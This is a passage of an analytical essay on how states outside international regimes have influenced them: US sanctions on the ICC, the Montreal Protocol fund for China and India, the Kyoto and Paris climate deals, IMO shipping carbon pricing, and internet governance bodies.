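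In August 2026, judges ordered the prosecutors to investigate the Taliban's persecution of women separately, according to *ICC separates Taliban probe from US case* (Brezar, 2026). On 12 November, the judges closed the rest of the original investigation, including the American part. ABC News' *International Criminal Court limits Afghanistan investigation to Taliban crimes* (2026) says the ruling cites "significant limitations" on the prosecution's ability to investigate and secure evidence. The prosecutors have appealed.

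It is unknown whether fear of sanctions affected the judges. The timing suggests that pressure worked, because the United States had demanded a formal end to this investigation and had imposed sanctions on the whole Court a month before the ruling. But the American part had been dormant since 2021, and the judges also closed the inquiry into Islamic State, according to The Express Tribune's *Judges close part of ICC Afghanistan investigations that could look at* (2026). The United States had no evident reason to want that second closure, so it supports the judges' explanation that the investigation was making no progress. American refusal to cooperate probably helped to stall it.

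The Court has pursued nationals of some states that are not parties to it. In March 2023 it issued a warrant for Russia's President Putin over the deportation of Ukrainian children. In November 2024 it issued warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over alleged crimes in Gaza, where it claims jurisdiction because Palestine is a party. American politicians had threatened sanctions before the Court issued the warrants for the Israelis, but those warrants were still outstanding in November 2026. If pressure has changed the Court's conduct, it has done so mainly where evidence was scarce and the accused would have been Americans.

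### What sanctions do to the Court

President Trump restored the power to sanction Court officials in February 2025. The United States had sanctioned nine by that December and thirteen current and former staff by November 2026. The sanctions freeze a person's assets under American control and bar American companies from providing them services. Banks elsewhere often cut off sanctioned people too, because the banks depend on access to the American financial system.

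Sanctions on the court itself could do much more damage. Pamuk's *Exclusive-US threatens new ICC sanctions unless court pledges not to prosecute Trump* lists paying staff, using bank accounts and running ordinary office software among the activities at risk. Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) reported that the United States sanctioned the court itself on 9 October 2026.

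An exemption from these sanctions permits the minimum transactions the Court needs to operate until 7 April 2027, according to a Kyodo report in 凤凰网's *国际刑事法院将与美谈判，力争解除制裁* (2026). News reports often describe that date simply as when the sanctions take effect. The earlier sanctions have already caused some disruption. Members normally meet in New York in years when they elect judges, but they moved the 2026 meeting to The Hague because the United States had sanctioned the Court's president, Tomoko Akane, and others.

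The American aim has also widened. *The US campaign against the ICC is heating up* (Anderson, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Trump called on every member to withdraw, and that some states had recently quit. When Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced the October sanctions, he promised to dismantle the Court "piece by piece" until it no longer threatened Americans (*The US hits the ICC with sweeping sanctions*, 2026). If the Court loses members or cannot pay its staff, the United States will have weakened the regime without redesigning it.

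### The demand to amend the Statute

Pamuk reported on 10 December 2025 that the Trump administration had demanded that the Court drop its investigations of Israeli leaders and formally end the inquiry into American troops in Afghanistan. The administration also demanded that the Court's Statute be amended so that the Court could not investigate Trump and his top officials. An American official said the administration feared prosecutions after Trump's term ends in 2029.

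Diplomats speaking to Middle East Eye described the proposed amendment more broadly, as a ban on prosecuting citizens of any state that has not joined the Rome Statute. The Rome conference had refused to consider a similar proposal 27 years earlier. By late 2026 the United States was openly asking for such a rule, as Dominican Republic Post's *Trump wants the ICC to change Rome Statute rules* (2026), reprinted from Al Jazeera, reports. In November, Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin also called for an end to the Court's jurisdiction over sitting heads of state.

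Only a party can propose an amendment, so the United States would need a member to act for it. A majority of those present and voting must then agree to consider the proposal. After that, the requirements depend on what it would change:

| What the amendment changes | Votes to adopt it if there is no consensus | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Most provisions, including the rules on jurisdiction and official immunity | Two-thirds of all parties (84 of 125) | For every party, one year after seven-eighths have ratified it (110 of 125) |
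| The crimes and their definitions, in Articles 5 to 8 | Two-thirds of all parties (84 of 125) | Only for parties that accept it, one year after they do |
| Listed institutional matters, such as judges' terms of office | Two-thirds of all parties (84 of 125) | For every party, six months after adoption |

Both American proposals belong in the first row, so sixteen parties could block either by not ratifying it, even if the other 109 ratified it. All 27 European Union member states are parties, and the Carnegie Endowment says the Union "vociferously rejected" the American campaign.

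European governments have a further reason to refuse. Middle East Eye points out that a ban on prosecuting citizens of non-parties would also end the Court's investigation of Russian crimes in Ukraine. The negotiators who rewrote the seabed rules could give the United States a reserved seat without giving Russia one, but writing a criminal law that protects Americans and not Russians is much harder. They also finished before the mining rules took effect, whereas the Court has been trying people for years. Its judges decide whether they have jurisdiction, and a side agreement between governments would not necessarily bind them.

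On 7 December 2026 the members in effect rejected the demand by leaving it out of their decisions. According to The Express Tribune's *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (2026), they unanimously adopted a resolution that reaffirms the Statute and creates a contact group of up to eleven states to talk with non-members. The group's first task is to get the sanctions lifted. It will report monthly but cannot decide for the members.

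These talks differ from the earlier bargaining example, in which members could gain a new participant by changing the rules. The United States is offering only to stop harming the Court, not to join or fund it. Members also cannot be sure that the offer would last. The Biden administration lifted the first sanctions in 2021, and the second Trump administration brought sanctions back within weeks of taking office. An amendment would bind the Court permanently, even if sanctions returned after the next American election.

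## Did climate and ozone treaties change to suit powers that stayed out?

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In June 1990 its members agreed to pay developing countries for the extra cost of complying, because China and India had refused to join without such payments. Unlike the seabed negotiators, the members were changing a treaty that had already taken effect, in January 1989.

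### The price of staying outside the ozone treaty

The Protocol covered CFCs, used in refrigerators, sprays and foams, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. Rich countries had to halve their CFC output. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could wait ten years, and the parties promised them help but created no fund to pay for it.

The UN Environment Programme's *Article 4* gives the Montreal Protocol's original rules on trade with non-members. Within a year of the treaty's start, members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members. They would later ban imports of listed products that contained the chemicals and consider banning goods made with them but not containing them. A non-member could be exempted from these import bans if the members found that it was obeying the treaty's controls.

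The trade rules divided the Chinese government. In *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, Zhao and Ortolano reconstruct the debate using interviews with officials. The State Planning Commission thought the country lacked the money and technology to replace CFCs, and the Ministry of Chemical Industry worried about its new factories. But the Ministry of Light Industry supervised refrigerator makers, who could not sell CFC refrigerators to member countries unless China joined. The ministries eventually agreed that China should stay out until the treaty guaranteed financial and technical aid.

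Chinese delegates proposed an international fund at the members' first meeting, in Helsinki in 1989, and India helped them win support. Developing countries that had already joined wanted money too. The two outsiders' bargaining power came from what they might produce later. The 60 members already accounted for over 90 per cent of the world's production and consumption of the chemicals. But according to Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil could have doubled the 1986 level of CFC production even if all four had kept to the Protocol's limits.

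### What China and India obtained in London

The members of the Montreal Protocol met in London on 27–29 June 1990, with China and India attending as non-members. They adopted an amendment that created a Multilateral Fund to meet "all agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra expense to developing countries of complying. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) reproduces the amendment and the budget. The fund started with $160 million for three years and could rise by up to $80 million "when more countries become Parties". Britain offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined.

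Developing countries also gained a strong say in running the fund. They hold seven of the fourteen seats on its Executive Committee, and donors hold the other seven. A contested decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority of each group, so four members of either group can block it if all fourteen vote.

The members added another clause acknowledging that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on the promised money and technology. If these did not arrive, a country could notify the members that it was unable to meet its obligations, and they could not start non-compliance proceedings against it while considering the matter.

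China and India gained less on technology. China had asked for free substitutes, and India wanted a firm duty to transfer the know-how because it feared depending on foreign manufacturers. The members promised only to take "every practicable step" to transfer technology on "fair and most favourable conditions". They also stated that the fund would not affect arrangements on other environmental problems.

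The same meeting made it harder to stay out. The 1987 text had barred only developing-country members from exporting the chemicals to non-members, and the amended text extended the ban to every member from 1993. This left China vulnerable, since it imported 40 per cent of the CFCs it used in 1991. The members also agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, or by 2010 for developing countries, instead of halving output as originally planned.

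At the end of the meeting, the Indian delegate said that the changes met many of the developing countries' concerns, and both delegations promised to recommend joining. China ratified the amended treaty in June 1991, and India joined a year later. In terms of the earlier bargaining example, the trade rules reduced their payoff from staying out, and the fund increased their payoff from joining. Pfluger thinks that both countries joined mainly for the aid, but that the trade sanctions also mattered.

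The fund would probably have existed in some form without China and India, because poorer members needed help. That need doesn't explain the $80 million reserve as easily, since members would add it only as others joined. In December 1992, a British minister told the UK Parliament (1992) that the fund was worth $240 million, the full amount. This is strong evidence that absent powers changed the treaty, and it contradicts the strong claim. China and India still had to accept the goal of eliminating the chemicals, under a stricter schedule than the one they had first refused.

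The concession also cost the donors little. Under the first budget, the United States would contribute at most $13.3 million a year, a quarter of the total. By May 1997 the fund had allocated about $570 million, of which China had received almost $150 million, according to *International Environment*, a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

China and India had less leverage once they were members. In late 1994 the fund was nearly $10 million short of what qualifying projects needed, and Zhao and Ortolano report that some experts thought donors had slowed their payments after developing countries ratified. India later asked for $250 million to close its CFC production. Down To Earth's *To fix the hole* (2000) reports that India got $82 million after four years of debate, although the World Bank had estimated the cost at $179 million. When members added the pesticide methyl bromide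 to the treaty, China wanted to test alternatives before ratifying the change, but it could not get more money for demonstration projects until it ratified.

### Kyoto and the Senate

The climate regime began with the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992, which the United States ratified that year. The convention set general duties but no binding limits on emissions. In 1995 its members agreed to negotiate such limits for industrialized countries only.

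In July 1997, before the negotiators had finished, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd–Hagel resolution. It advised against signing any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that limited industrialized countries' emissions without requiring developing countries to limit theirs in the same period. The resolution was not legally binding, but it made a two-thirds majority unlikely for any treaty that did not limit developing countries' emissions.

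The Kyoto Protocol, adopted that December, gave the United States a target of keeping its average emissions over 2008–2012 at 7 per cent below the 1990 level. China and India had no targets. American negotiators had won a system for trading emission allowances, but President Clinton never sent the treaty to the Senate. In March 2001 President George W. Bush rejected it, citing the exemption for developing countries and the cost to the economy.

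The European Union decided to go ahead without the United States, whose absence made Kyoto's rule for entry into force much harder to satisfy. At least 55 countries had to ratify, including industrialized countries that together had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The table attached to the Kyoto conference's report put the American share at 36.1 per cent, Russia's at 17.4, Japan's at 8.5 and Australia's at 2.1. Subtracting the countries that stay out gives the following results.

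| Industrialized countries that stay out | Share of 1990 emissions left | Can the treaty take effect? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | Yes |
| United States | 63.9% | Yes |
| United States and Russia | 46.5% | No |
| United States and Japan | 55.4% | Yes, by 0.4 points |
| United States and Australia | 61.8% | Yes |
| United States, Australia and Japan | 53.3% | No |

Russia gained a veto over the Kyoto Protocol when the United States withdrew, because the remaining industrialized countries could then lose only 8.9 percentage points of emissions and still meet the threshold for the treaty to take effect. Japan's share was slightly too small for a veto, but if Japan stayed out, nearly every other industrialized country had to ratify. Australia's refusal in 2002 made Japan's ratification necessary too. If the United States had joined, the treaty could have taken effect without either Russia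 or Japan.

Japan and Russia used this position at talks in Bonn and Marrakesh in 2001. Japan won the right to count up to 13 million tonnes of carbon a year absorbed by managed forests, which covered nearly two-thirds of the 6 per cent cut it had promised. The Bonn deal allowed Russia 17.6 million tonnes, and Russia got this raised to 33 million in Marrakesh. Before Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, European governments had refused generous forest credits to the United States, and the dispute helped break up the talks in The Hague in November 2000.

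Japan ratified in June 2002, but Russia waited. In May 2004 the European Union settled its terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said this would help with Kyoto. The countries that had ratified by then accounted for 44.2 per cent of the emissions. Russia's ratification raised the total to 61.6 per cent, and Kyoto took effect in February 2005.

The American rejection of the Kyoto Protocol gave leverage to countries that had helped write the treaty but had not yet ratified it. Members changed the forest rules to keep Japan and Russia. The United States got no change in the rule it had objected to most. The treaty covered much less of the world's emissions than its founders had planned.

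### How targets became national pledges

The United States could still influence later climate agreements from inside because it had never left the 1992 convention. Its position differed in this from that of China and India before 1990. The climate talks worked by consensus, so American delegates had a say in any successor to Kyoto even though the United States was not a party to Kyoto.

At the 2009 Copenhagen conference, President Obama and the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa drafted an accord under which countries would list their own targets or actions. Several governments objected and the conference only "took note" of it, but the next year's conference brought the pledges into the UN process. In 2011 governments agreed to negotiate a new agreement "applicable to all Parties", and in 2013 they invited every country to prepare a nationally determined contribution, a climate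 target it sets for itself.

Canada withdrew from Kyoto, and Japan and Russia refused targets for the second period, which began in 2013. They complained that the largest emitters, China and the United States, had no obligations under the treaty. America's absence helped to discredit Kyoto's design, although China's rapid growth would have strained it even if the United States had joined.

Under the Paris Agreement of December 2015, every country sets its own target. The Obama administration needed an agreement it could join without the Senate's approval, because it had no prospect of two-thirds support there. In June 2015, Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister who would chair the conference, said publicly that the agreement needed a formula that avoided Congress. His remark is unusually direct evidence of why other governments conceded.

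Several features made this possible:

| Matter | What the Paris Agreement provides | Why this helped avoid a Senate vote |
|---|---|---|
| Size of emission cuts | Each country chooses its own target, which a public registry records outside the treaty | The Senate had no binding number to approve |
| Duty to act | Countries must submit new targets every five years and pursue measures "with the aim of achieving" them | A country that misses its target does not automatically break the treaty |
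| Money | Rich countries pay "in continuation of their existing obligations", and a separate decision contains the $100 billion goal | The administration could argue that it had accepted no new duty to pay |
| Compliance | An expert committee gives advice and cannot punish | No outside body could penalize the United States |

Article 4.4 of the final draft of the Paris Agreement said that developed countries "shall" take the lead by setting economy-wide targets to cut emissions. American lawyers read this as a new legal obligation, and Secretary of State John Kerry told the French hosts that the United States could not accept it. UN staff then read out a list of technical corrections that changed "shall" to "should", and the conference adopted the text within minutes.

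Obama brought the United States into the Paris Agreement in 2016 by executive action. Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026) explains that his administration argued the agreement did not need Senate consent because its targets were not binding. Supporters of this view add that the agreement elaborates the 1992 UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved.

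The rule for entry into force changed too. Paris required ratification by 55 countries with 55 per cent of global emissions. China had the largest share, about 20 per cent, so no single country could block the agreement as Russia could have blocked Kyoto.

### Did China and India want the same design?

China and India would probably have preferred national pledges whatever the United States did. Both had resisted binding limits on their own emissions since the 1990s. Self-set targets let them join an agreement for all countries without accepting a cap that others had chosen. The idea was also older than Kyoto, since Japan had proposed "pledge and review" during the 1991 talks. In 2014 New Zealand proposed a duty to submit a target that would not itself be legally binding, and the American negotiator Todd Stern welcomed it.

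This explanation fits the general shape of the Paris Agreement well. The European Union and many island states wanted binding targets, but they could not get a universal agreement on them while the United States, China and India all objected. Even if the United States had supported binding targets in 2015, China and India would very likely still have refused them for themselves.

The shared preference does not explain the wording of Article 4.4. The article's sentence covered only developed countries, and developing countries had spent years arguing that rich countries should have firmer duties. China and India had no evident reason to weaken it. The United States asked for the change, which solved a specifically American legal problem. Other rich countries may have welcomed the softer verb, but they did not need it to join.

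Paris also met only part of the Senate's 1997 demand, the Byrd–Hagel resolution. Every country now had to submit a target, which ended Kyoto's sharp division between rich and poor countries. But Byrd–Hagel had called for mandatory limits for developing countries, and Paris lets China and India decide how ambitious their targets are.

Most likely, several large emitters produced the general design of the Paris Agreement together and the United States determined some of its legal details. Fear of another Senate rejection strengthened the American position, much as the League's history had in 1945. But the United States was bargaining as a member of the 1992 convention, so Paris is weaker evidence than the Multilateral Fund of what an outsider can achieve.

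### The American exits of 2026

Because the Senate was not involved in the process, later presidents could easily leave the Paris Agreement. President Trump took the United States out in November 2020, and President Biden brought it back within months. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations' *Depositary Notification C.N.71.2025.TREATIES-XXVII.7.d* (2025).

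In January 2026 Trump also announced that the United States would leave the 1992 convention, which no country had done before. The government lodged its notice on 27 February 2026, and the United Nations' *Depositary Notification C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7* (2026) states that withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027. The United States was therefore still legally a party in December 2026, although news reports often describe it as already out. By then it had stopped paying its dues and sending delegations.

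American law does not settle whether a president acting alone can leave a treaty that the Senate approved. The Supreme Court declined to decide the question in *Goldwater v. Carter* in 1979. Sue Biniaz, an American lawyer who helped design the Paris Agreement, told Carbon Brief that under the mainstream view, a president can withdraw alone. Experts disagree more about how the United States could rejoin. Some argue that the Senate's 1992 consent to the climate convention still stands, so a future president could rejoin 90 days after filing a document. Joanna Depledge, a historian of the climate talks, thinks that a new Senate vote would be necessary and that the United States therefore cannot rejoin for now. Only parties to the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so the United States would have to rejoin the convention to rejoin Paris.

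The remaining members have not offered the United States new terms. Naharnet's *Democrats attend UN climate talks* (2026) reported that American state and local officials attended the November 2026 conference in Antalya, Turkey, only as observers. The main dispute there was between other governments. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the European Union, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected the proposed "Antalya pact", which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the European Union for insisting on fossil fuel language that many developing countries would not accept. Their publisher, Third World Network, is an advocacy group that follows the talks from a developing-country viewpoint.

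The conference still agreed on 36 agenda items, including arrangements to move a climate adaptation fund from the Kyoto Protocol to the Paris Agreement, as Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* reports. It is hard to tell how much the American absence contributed to the pact's failure. Biniaz had warned in January that the talks would lose a country that had often brokered compromises. But similar disputes over fossil fuels and money had troubled earlier conferences that the United States attended.

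Members also have one less reason to bargain for the United States' return, because the philanthropist Michael Bloomberg and other donors have promised to cover its share of the convention's core budget, normally about 22 per cent.

### A carbon price for ships

The United States has had more success at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, where it is still a member. *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?* (Zaritsky and Patrick, 2026) explains the Net-Zero Framework, the plan that the United States opposes. Large ships would have to meet two standards for fuel emissions, which would both tighten every year. A ship that missed the stricter standard would pay a fee into an IMO fund, and one that also missed the looser standard would pay more. The fund would reward the cleanest ships and help poorer countries.

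In April 2025 American diplomats walked out of the talks and threatened "reciprocal measures" against countries that supported the plan. Members approved the plan anyway, by 63 votes to 16. The Americans returned for the adoption meeting in October and threatened governments and negotiators with tariffs and visa restrictions. Saudi Arabia then moved to adjourn for a year. The motion needed only a simple majority and passed by 57 votes to 49, whereas adoption would have needed two-thirds of the treaty members voting.

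In September 2026, the framework survived another round of talks largely intact (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*). Two months later, Laura DiBella, chair of the US Federal Maritime Commission, set out American conditions for an alternative. These conditions, listed in Ship & Bunker's *US Says IMO Net-Zero Framework "Cannot Be Adopted, Will Never Be Enforced"* (2026), include a single emissions target, voluntary compliance, no carbon tax or IMO fund, and acceptance of liquefied natural gas, of which the United States is the largest exporter.

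On 4 December 2026 the members put off adoption a second time. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), they approved a weaker outline as the basis for further talks. It would begin with one emissions target and split it into two at an unspecified date. It would also let companies invest in clean shipping projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the fund. MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026) reports that a carbon price cannot now begin before 2029, and that the first possible year of compliance is 2030.

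The single starting target matches part of the American demand. A group that included Saudi Arabia and Iraq proposed the investment option, so other oil producers were also responsible for it. The United States has not obtained a purely voluntary system, and most members still support the original framework.

The sequence suggests that membership helped the United States. Its walkout in April 2025 did not stop the vote, but six months later its side defeated the plan with a procedural motion that only members could propose and pass. However, the threats also became more specific in those months, and a non-member could have made the same threats. The case therefore cannot show how much of the result came from membership rather than American economic power.

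The members plan to resume talks in April 2027. Tonga has warned that the outline only postpones the main disputes, and Tuvalu's foreign minister has said that island states may take the issue to the International Court of Justice.

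## Could governments absent from the internet's founding bodies change them later?

American government agencies paid for much of the early internet, and engineers worked out its technical rules as it grew, without a founding treaty. One of those agencies, the National Science Foundation, banned commercial traffic from the parts it funded until October 1992, according to the Internet Society's *IANA Timeline* (2017). Most other governments, including China's, took no part in drafting the rules, whereas the United States had taken part in the drafting in most of the earlier cases.

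### Who runs what

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the protocols, the common rules that computers follow to exchange data. Anyone may take part for free, decisions need consensus, and companies choose whether to adopt the results, as the Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) explains. The Internet Society is a non-profit that helps fund the IETF and campaigns against giving governments more control.

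The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates domain names, such as those ending in .com or .cn, and the central pool of numerical addresses. It is a private non-profit company in California. The American government pushed for its creation in 1998 and supervised it by contract until 2016.

The contract mattered most for the root zone file, the master directory of endings such as .cn. If China wanted to change the entry for .cn, ICANN processed the request. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, then checked that ICANN had followed its procedures and authorized the company Verisign to make the change. NTIA's *Q and A on IANA Stewardship Transition* calls this role "largely clerical". Other governments worried that the United States could, in principle, refuse a change to another country's domain.

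| Body | What it does | Who decides | What a government can do there |
|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | Writes internet protocols | Whoever takes part, by consensus | Send engineers, with no vote or veto |
| ICANN | Coordinates names and addresses | A board that industry, technical and user groups mostly choose | Advise the board |
| ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee | Advises ICANN on public policy | Governments, by consensus | Join, speak and object |
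| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Coordinates radio frequencies, telecommunications standards and treaties | 194 member states | Vote |

The Governmental Advisory Committee has met since 1999, and ICANN (2009) described it as neither a decision-making body nor an intergovernmental organization. The ITU dates from 1865 and is now a UN agency. More than a thousand companies, universities and other groups also belong to it, but only states vote.

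### Why compatibility protects the founders' rules

Two computers can communicate directly only if they use compatible protocols, so a protocol becomes more useful as more people adopt it. A better design may fail because the first people to switch would have few others to talk to. This lock-in is unusually strong and doesn't depend on anyone's veto.

Even the founders have found their own rules hard to replace. In the 1990s the IETF published IPv6 to succeed the main internet protocol because addresses were running out. Three decades later, only about half of Google's users connect to Google over IPv6, and the ITU still has a resolution encouraging countries to switch.

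An outsider with a rival network would face a larger problem. China has about 1.1 billion of the world's roughly 6 billion internet users. If it moved to an incompatible network, its users would lose contact with about 82 per cent of internet users, while everyone else would lose about 18 per cent. The practical loss would be smaller, because gateways could translate between the networks and many Chinese users mostly visit Chinese sites, but China would still lose more than the countries it was trying to pressure.

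Absent governments also had less to offer than the states outside the seabed treaty, whose money and companies the treaty's members needed. Universities and companies around the world connected to the internet without waiting for their governments to join any governing body. A government that boycotted ICANN therefore withheld very little, and its people could still use the network.

### Two summits and a forum

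Governments that wanted a larger role took the dispute to the United Nations' World Summit on the Information Society, which met in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. China, Brazil, Iran and others wanted governments to supervise the internet's names and numbers jointly. In June 2005 the United States announced that it would keep its role in authorizing changes to the root zone. That September even the European Union proposed giving governments a shared say over general principles. The United States could refuse because the contract was its own and no summit vote could cancel it.

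The final text, the Tunis Agenda, recognized that all governments should have an equal role in international internet governance. It called for "enhanced cooperation" among them on issues other than day-to-day technical matters, but created no body to carry this out. It also asked the UN Secretary-General to convene the Internet Governance Forum, where governments, companies, engineers and campaigners have met every year since 2006. The Forum cannot make binding decisions or supervise ICANN.

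The two summits had achieved little, and China soon said so. CircleID's *China Calls for End to Internet Governance Forum* (2009) reported that in May 2009 China's delegate called for intergovernmental talks in place of the Forum. That month Viviane Reding, a European commissioner, proposed a "G12 for Internet Governance" to oversee a reformed ICANN. Neither proposal was adopted.

### The treaty that 55 delegations did not sign

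States that wanted more government control had a better chance in the ITU, where they could win votes. In December 2012 delegates from 151 states met in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty on services such as international telephone calls. Russia, China and several Arab states had proposed giving states equal rights to manage internet names and addresses, but they withdrew the proposal during the conference.

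The final treaty was much milder. It states that the regulations do not address the content of telecommunications, according to ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai* (2012). But it contains articles on network security and unsolicited bulk messages, and the conference adopted a non-binding resolution on the ITU's role in the internet. The United States and its allies saw these as a first step towards government control. The talks broke down over a vote on states' right of access to international networks.

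Of 144 eligible delegations, 89 signed the 2012 International Telecommunication Regulations and 55 did not. Intellectual Property Watch's *WCIT Split After Split Vote On Internet Governance Resolution* (2012) lists the United States, the European Union, Japan, Kenya, Costa Rica and Colombia among those that could keep to the old rules. The Caribbean Telecommunications Union's presentation *The International Telecommunication Regulations* (2025) explains that the 1988 version still governs dealings between states that accepted the 2012 version and states that did not, unless a state that accepted the 2012 version denounces the 1988 one.

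The majority had won the vote without changing how the internet worked. Much of the world's internet industry was in countries that refused to sign, and companies mostly connected their networks through private contracts. BusinessTech's *Global telecom treaty signed by 89 nations* (2012) predicted little effect on carriers or users. Later evidence is mixed. ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (2026) describes one regional survey that found no operators using the regulations and another that found operators applying them in their contracts. Governments on opposite sides of the dispute supplied these findings, so neither survey is neutral.

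### New IP

In September 2019 the Chinese equipment maker Huawei proposed a new set of protocols, called New IP, to the ITU. Chinese state telecommunications companies and the industry ministry backed it. They argued that existing protocols could not guarantee the speed and reliability that future uses, such as holographic calls, would need. Critics in Western governments and companies feared that the new design would make it easier to identify users and cut them off.

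The IETF replied in 2020 that engineers could meet these needs by extending the current protocols, and that replacing them wholesale would be harmful. The ITU never adopted New IP, although related ideas returned under other names. Even if it had, the plan's backers would have had to persuade network operators abroad to buy and install new equipment, because ITU standards are normally voluntary.

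Huawei's engineers were already active in the IETF, the body whose work the company wanted to replace, but Huawei took the plan to an organization where the Chinese government had a vote. Winning votes there could not solve the compatibility problem.

### What China gained by taking part

The Chinese government stayed away from ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee for most of the 2000s, mainly because Taiwan took part. Patience reported in Tech Monitor that Taiwan and Hong Kong attended an early meeting as separate "economies". *Composição do GAC*, a membership list from June 2009, shows China back on the committee and "Chinese Taipei" still a member. Beijing tolerated that name in other organizations, but it had not got Taiwan removed from the committee.

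Experts could take part even when their government did not. Hualin Qian, a Chinese computer scientist, sat on ICANN's board from 2003 to 2006, while his government was boycotting the committee. Engineers from China, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea together wrote guidelines for registering domain names in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which the IETF published in 2004. A country can therefore influence the rules while its government is absent, which is hardly possible in a treaty organization. A government that does join the committee still gets no vote on ICANN's board or in the IETF.

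In June 2010 ICANN's board approved country domains in Chinese script, to be run by registries in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan (ICANN, 2010). ICANN had proposed non-Latin domains before China returned. A newspaper column reposted on the blog Starting Points suggested that the prospect of such domains might explain why Beijing had sent a senior official to ICANN for the first time since 2001. If so, the rule change helped bring China back rather than resulting from its return.

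Russia's experience also suggests that membership in ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee was not essential. Russia attended the committee's October 2009 meeting only as an invited country, according to the *GAC Communiqué* (2009), but its Cyrillic domain began working in May 2010, before the Chinese ones.

Chinese participation in standards work grew considerably. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that China had sent the ITU 830 technical documents on wired communications the previous year, more than South Korea, the United States and Japan combined. A Chinese official, Houlin Zhao, led the ITU from 2015 to 2022. At the IETF, Huawei became one of the companies whose employees wrote the most standards. Chinese representation was smaller at the Internet Governance Forum, where three of the 55 advisory group members in 2014 were Chinese, according to China's domain registry, CNNIC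 (2014).

These figures measure activity better than influence, since a company can submit many documents that nobody adopts. Huawei's engineers may also be pursuing the company's commercial interests more than the government's. Still, by taking part, Chinese engineers helped develop standards that networks around the world now use, including newer methods of routing traffic. Participation was a good way to add to the founders' design but, as New IP showed, a poor way to replace it.

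### Controlling the network at home

China has mainly been concerned with what its own people can read and publish, and it did not need new global rules to control that. It filters foreign websites at its borders and requires domestic companies to remove banned material. In 2006 it began offering Chinese-script domain names at home, four years before ICANN approved them globally. Russia passed a law in 2019 that lets the state route internet traffic centrally and requires a national system for looking up domain names.

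The internet's founding bodies cannot stop a government from blocking sites in its own country. The protocols do not require a country to let its people open every site, and the Tunis Agenda calls policy on internet-related public issues the "sovereign right of States". Blocking has been far more effective for controlling content than the summits or the Dubai treaty. It limits what people in that country can reach online but does not change the rules for everyone else.

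It also leaves the government exposed to changes others make to the protocols. After Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, revealed mass surveillance by the United States in 2013, the IETF declared such monitoring an attack on the internet and put more effort into encryption. Some of the resulting designs hide the name of the site a user visits, which makes filtering harder. In 2020 researchers found that China was blocking connections that used one of them. A government can block such connections at home, but it still has to persuade the engineers if it wants a different protocol.

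### Why did the United States give up its contract?

The United States, which founded these institutions, also made the largest change to them. It had intended from the start to hand its role to the private sector, but repeatedly put this off. Christopher Wilkinson, a former European Commission official who helped create ICANN, had expected the handover by about 2003, according to *Last Formal Tie To Historic US Internet Control Is Cut* (Ermert, 2016). In September 2009 the United States replaced one ICANN agreement with a looser one, the Affirmation of Commitments, which gave other governments a part in reviewing ICANN's work. The United States kept the contract covering the root zone.

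Snowden's disclosures ended the delay. The contract gave the United States no power to read internet traffic, but the scandal made any special American role harder to defend. In October 2013 the heads of ICANN, the IETF and other technical bodies called for a faster transfer of ICANN's functions to global control. On 14 March 2014 the NTIA announced that it was ready to give up the contract. Ermert describes the announcement as an effort to regain lost ground in international diplomacy.

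The United States required any replacement to have broad support, preserve the internet's openness and stability, satisfy the users of ICANN's services and strengthen the multistakeholder model, in which companies, engineers and civil groups take part in decisions alongside governments. In *Testimony of Assistant Secretary Strickling*, Lawrence Strickling, the head of the NTIA, added that the agency would not accept a solution led by governments or an intergovernmental organization. ICANN submitted a plan in March 2016, and the NTIA approved it that June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance*. Four American states sued to stop the transfer, but a federal court in Texas denied their request, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016.

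Governments as a group gained a little influence. ICANN's board now needs a 60 per cent vote, previously a simple majority, to reject advice that the Governmental Advisory Committee has given by consensus. But one formal objection prevents a consensus, so the United States can still block such advice as an ordinary member of the committee.

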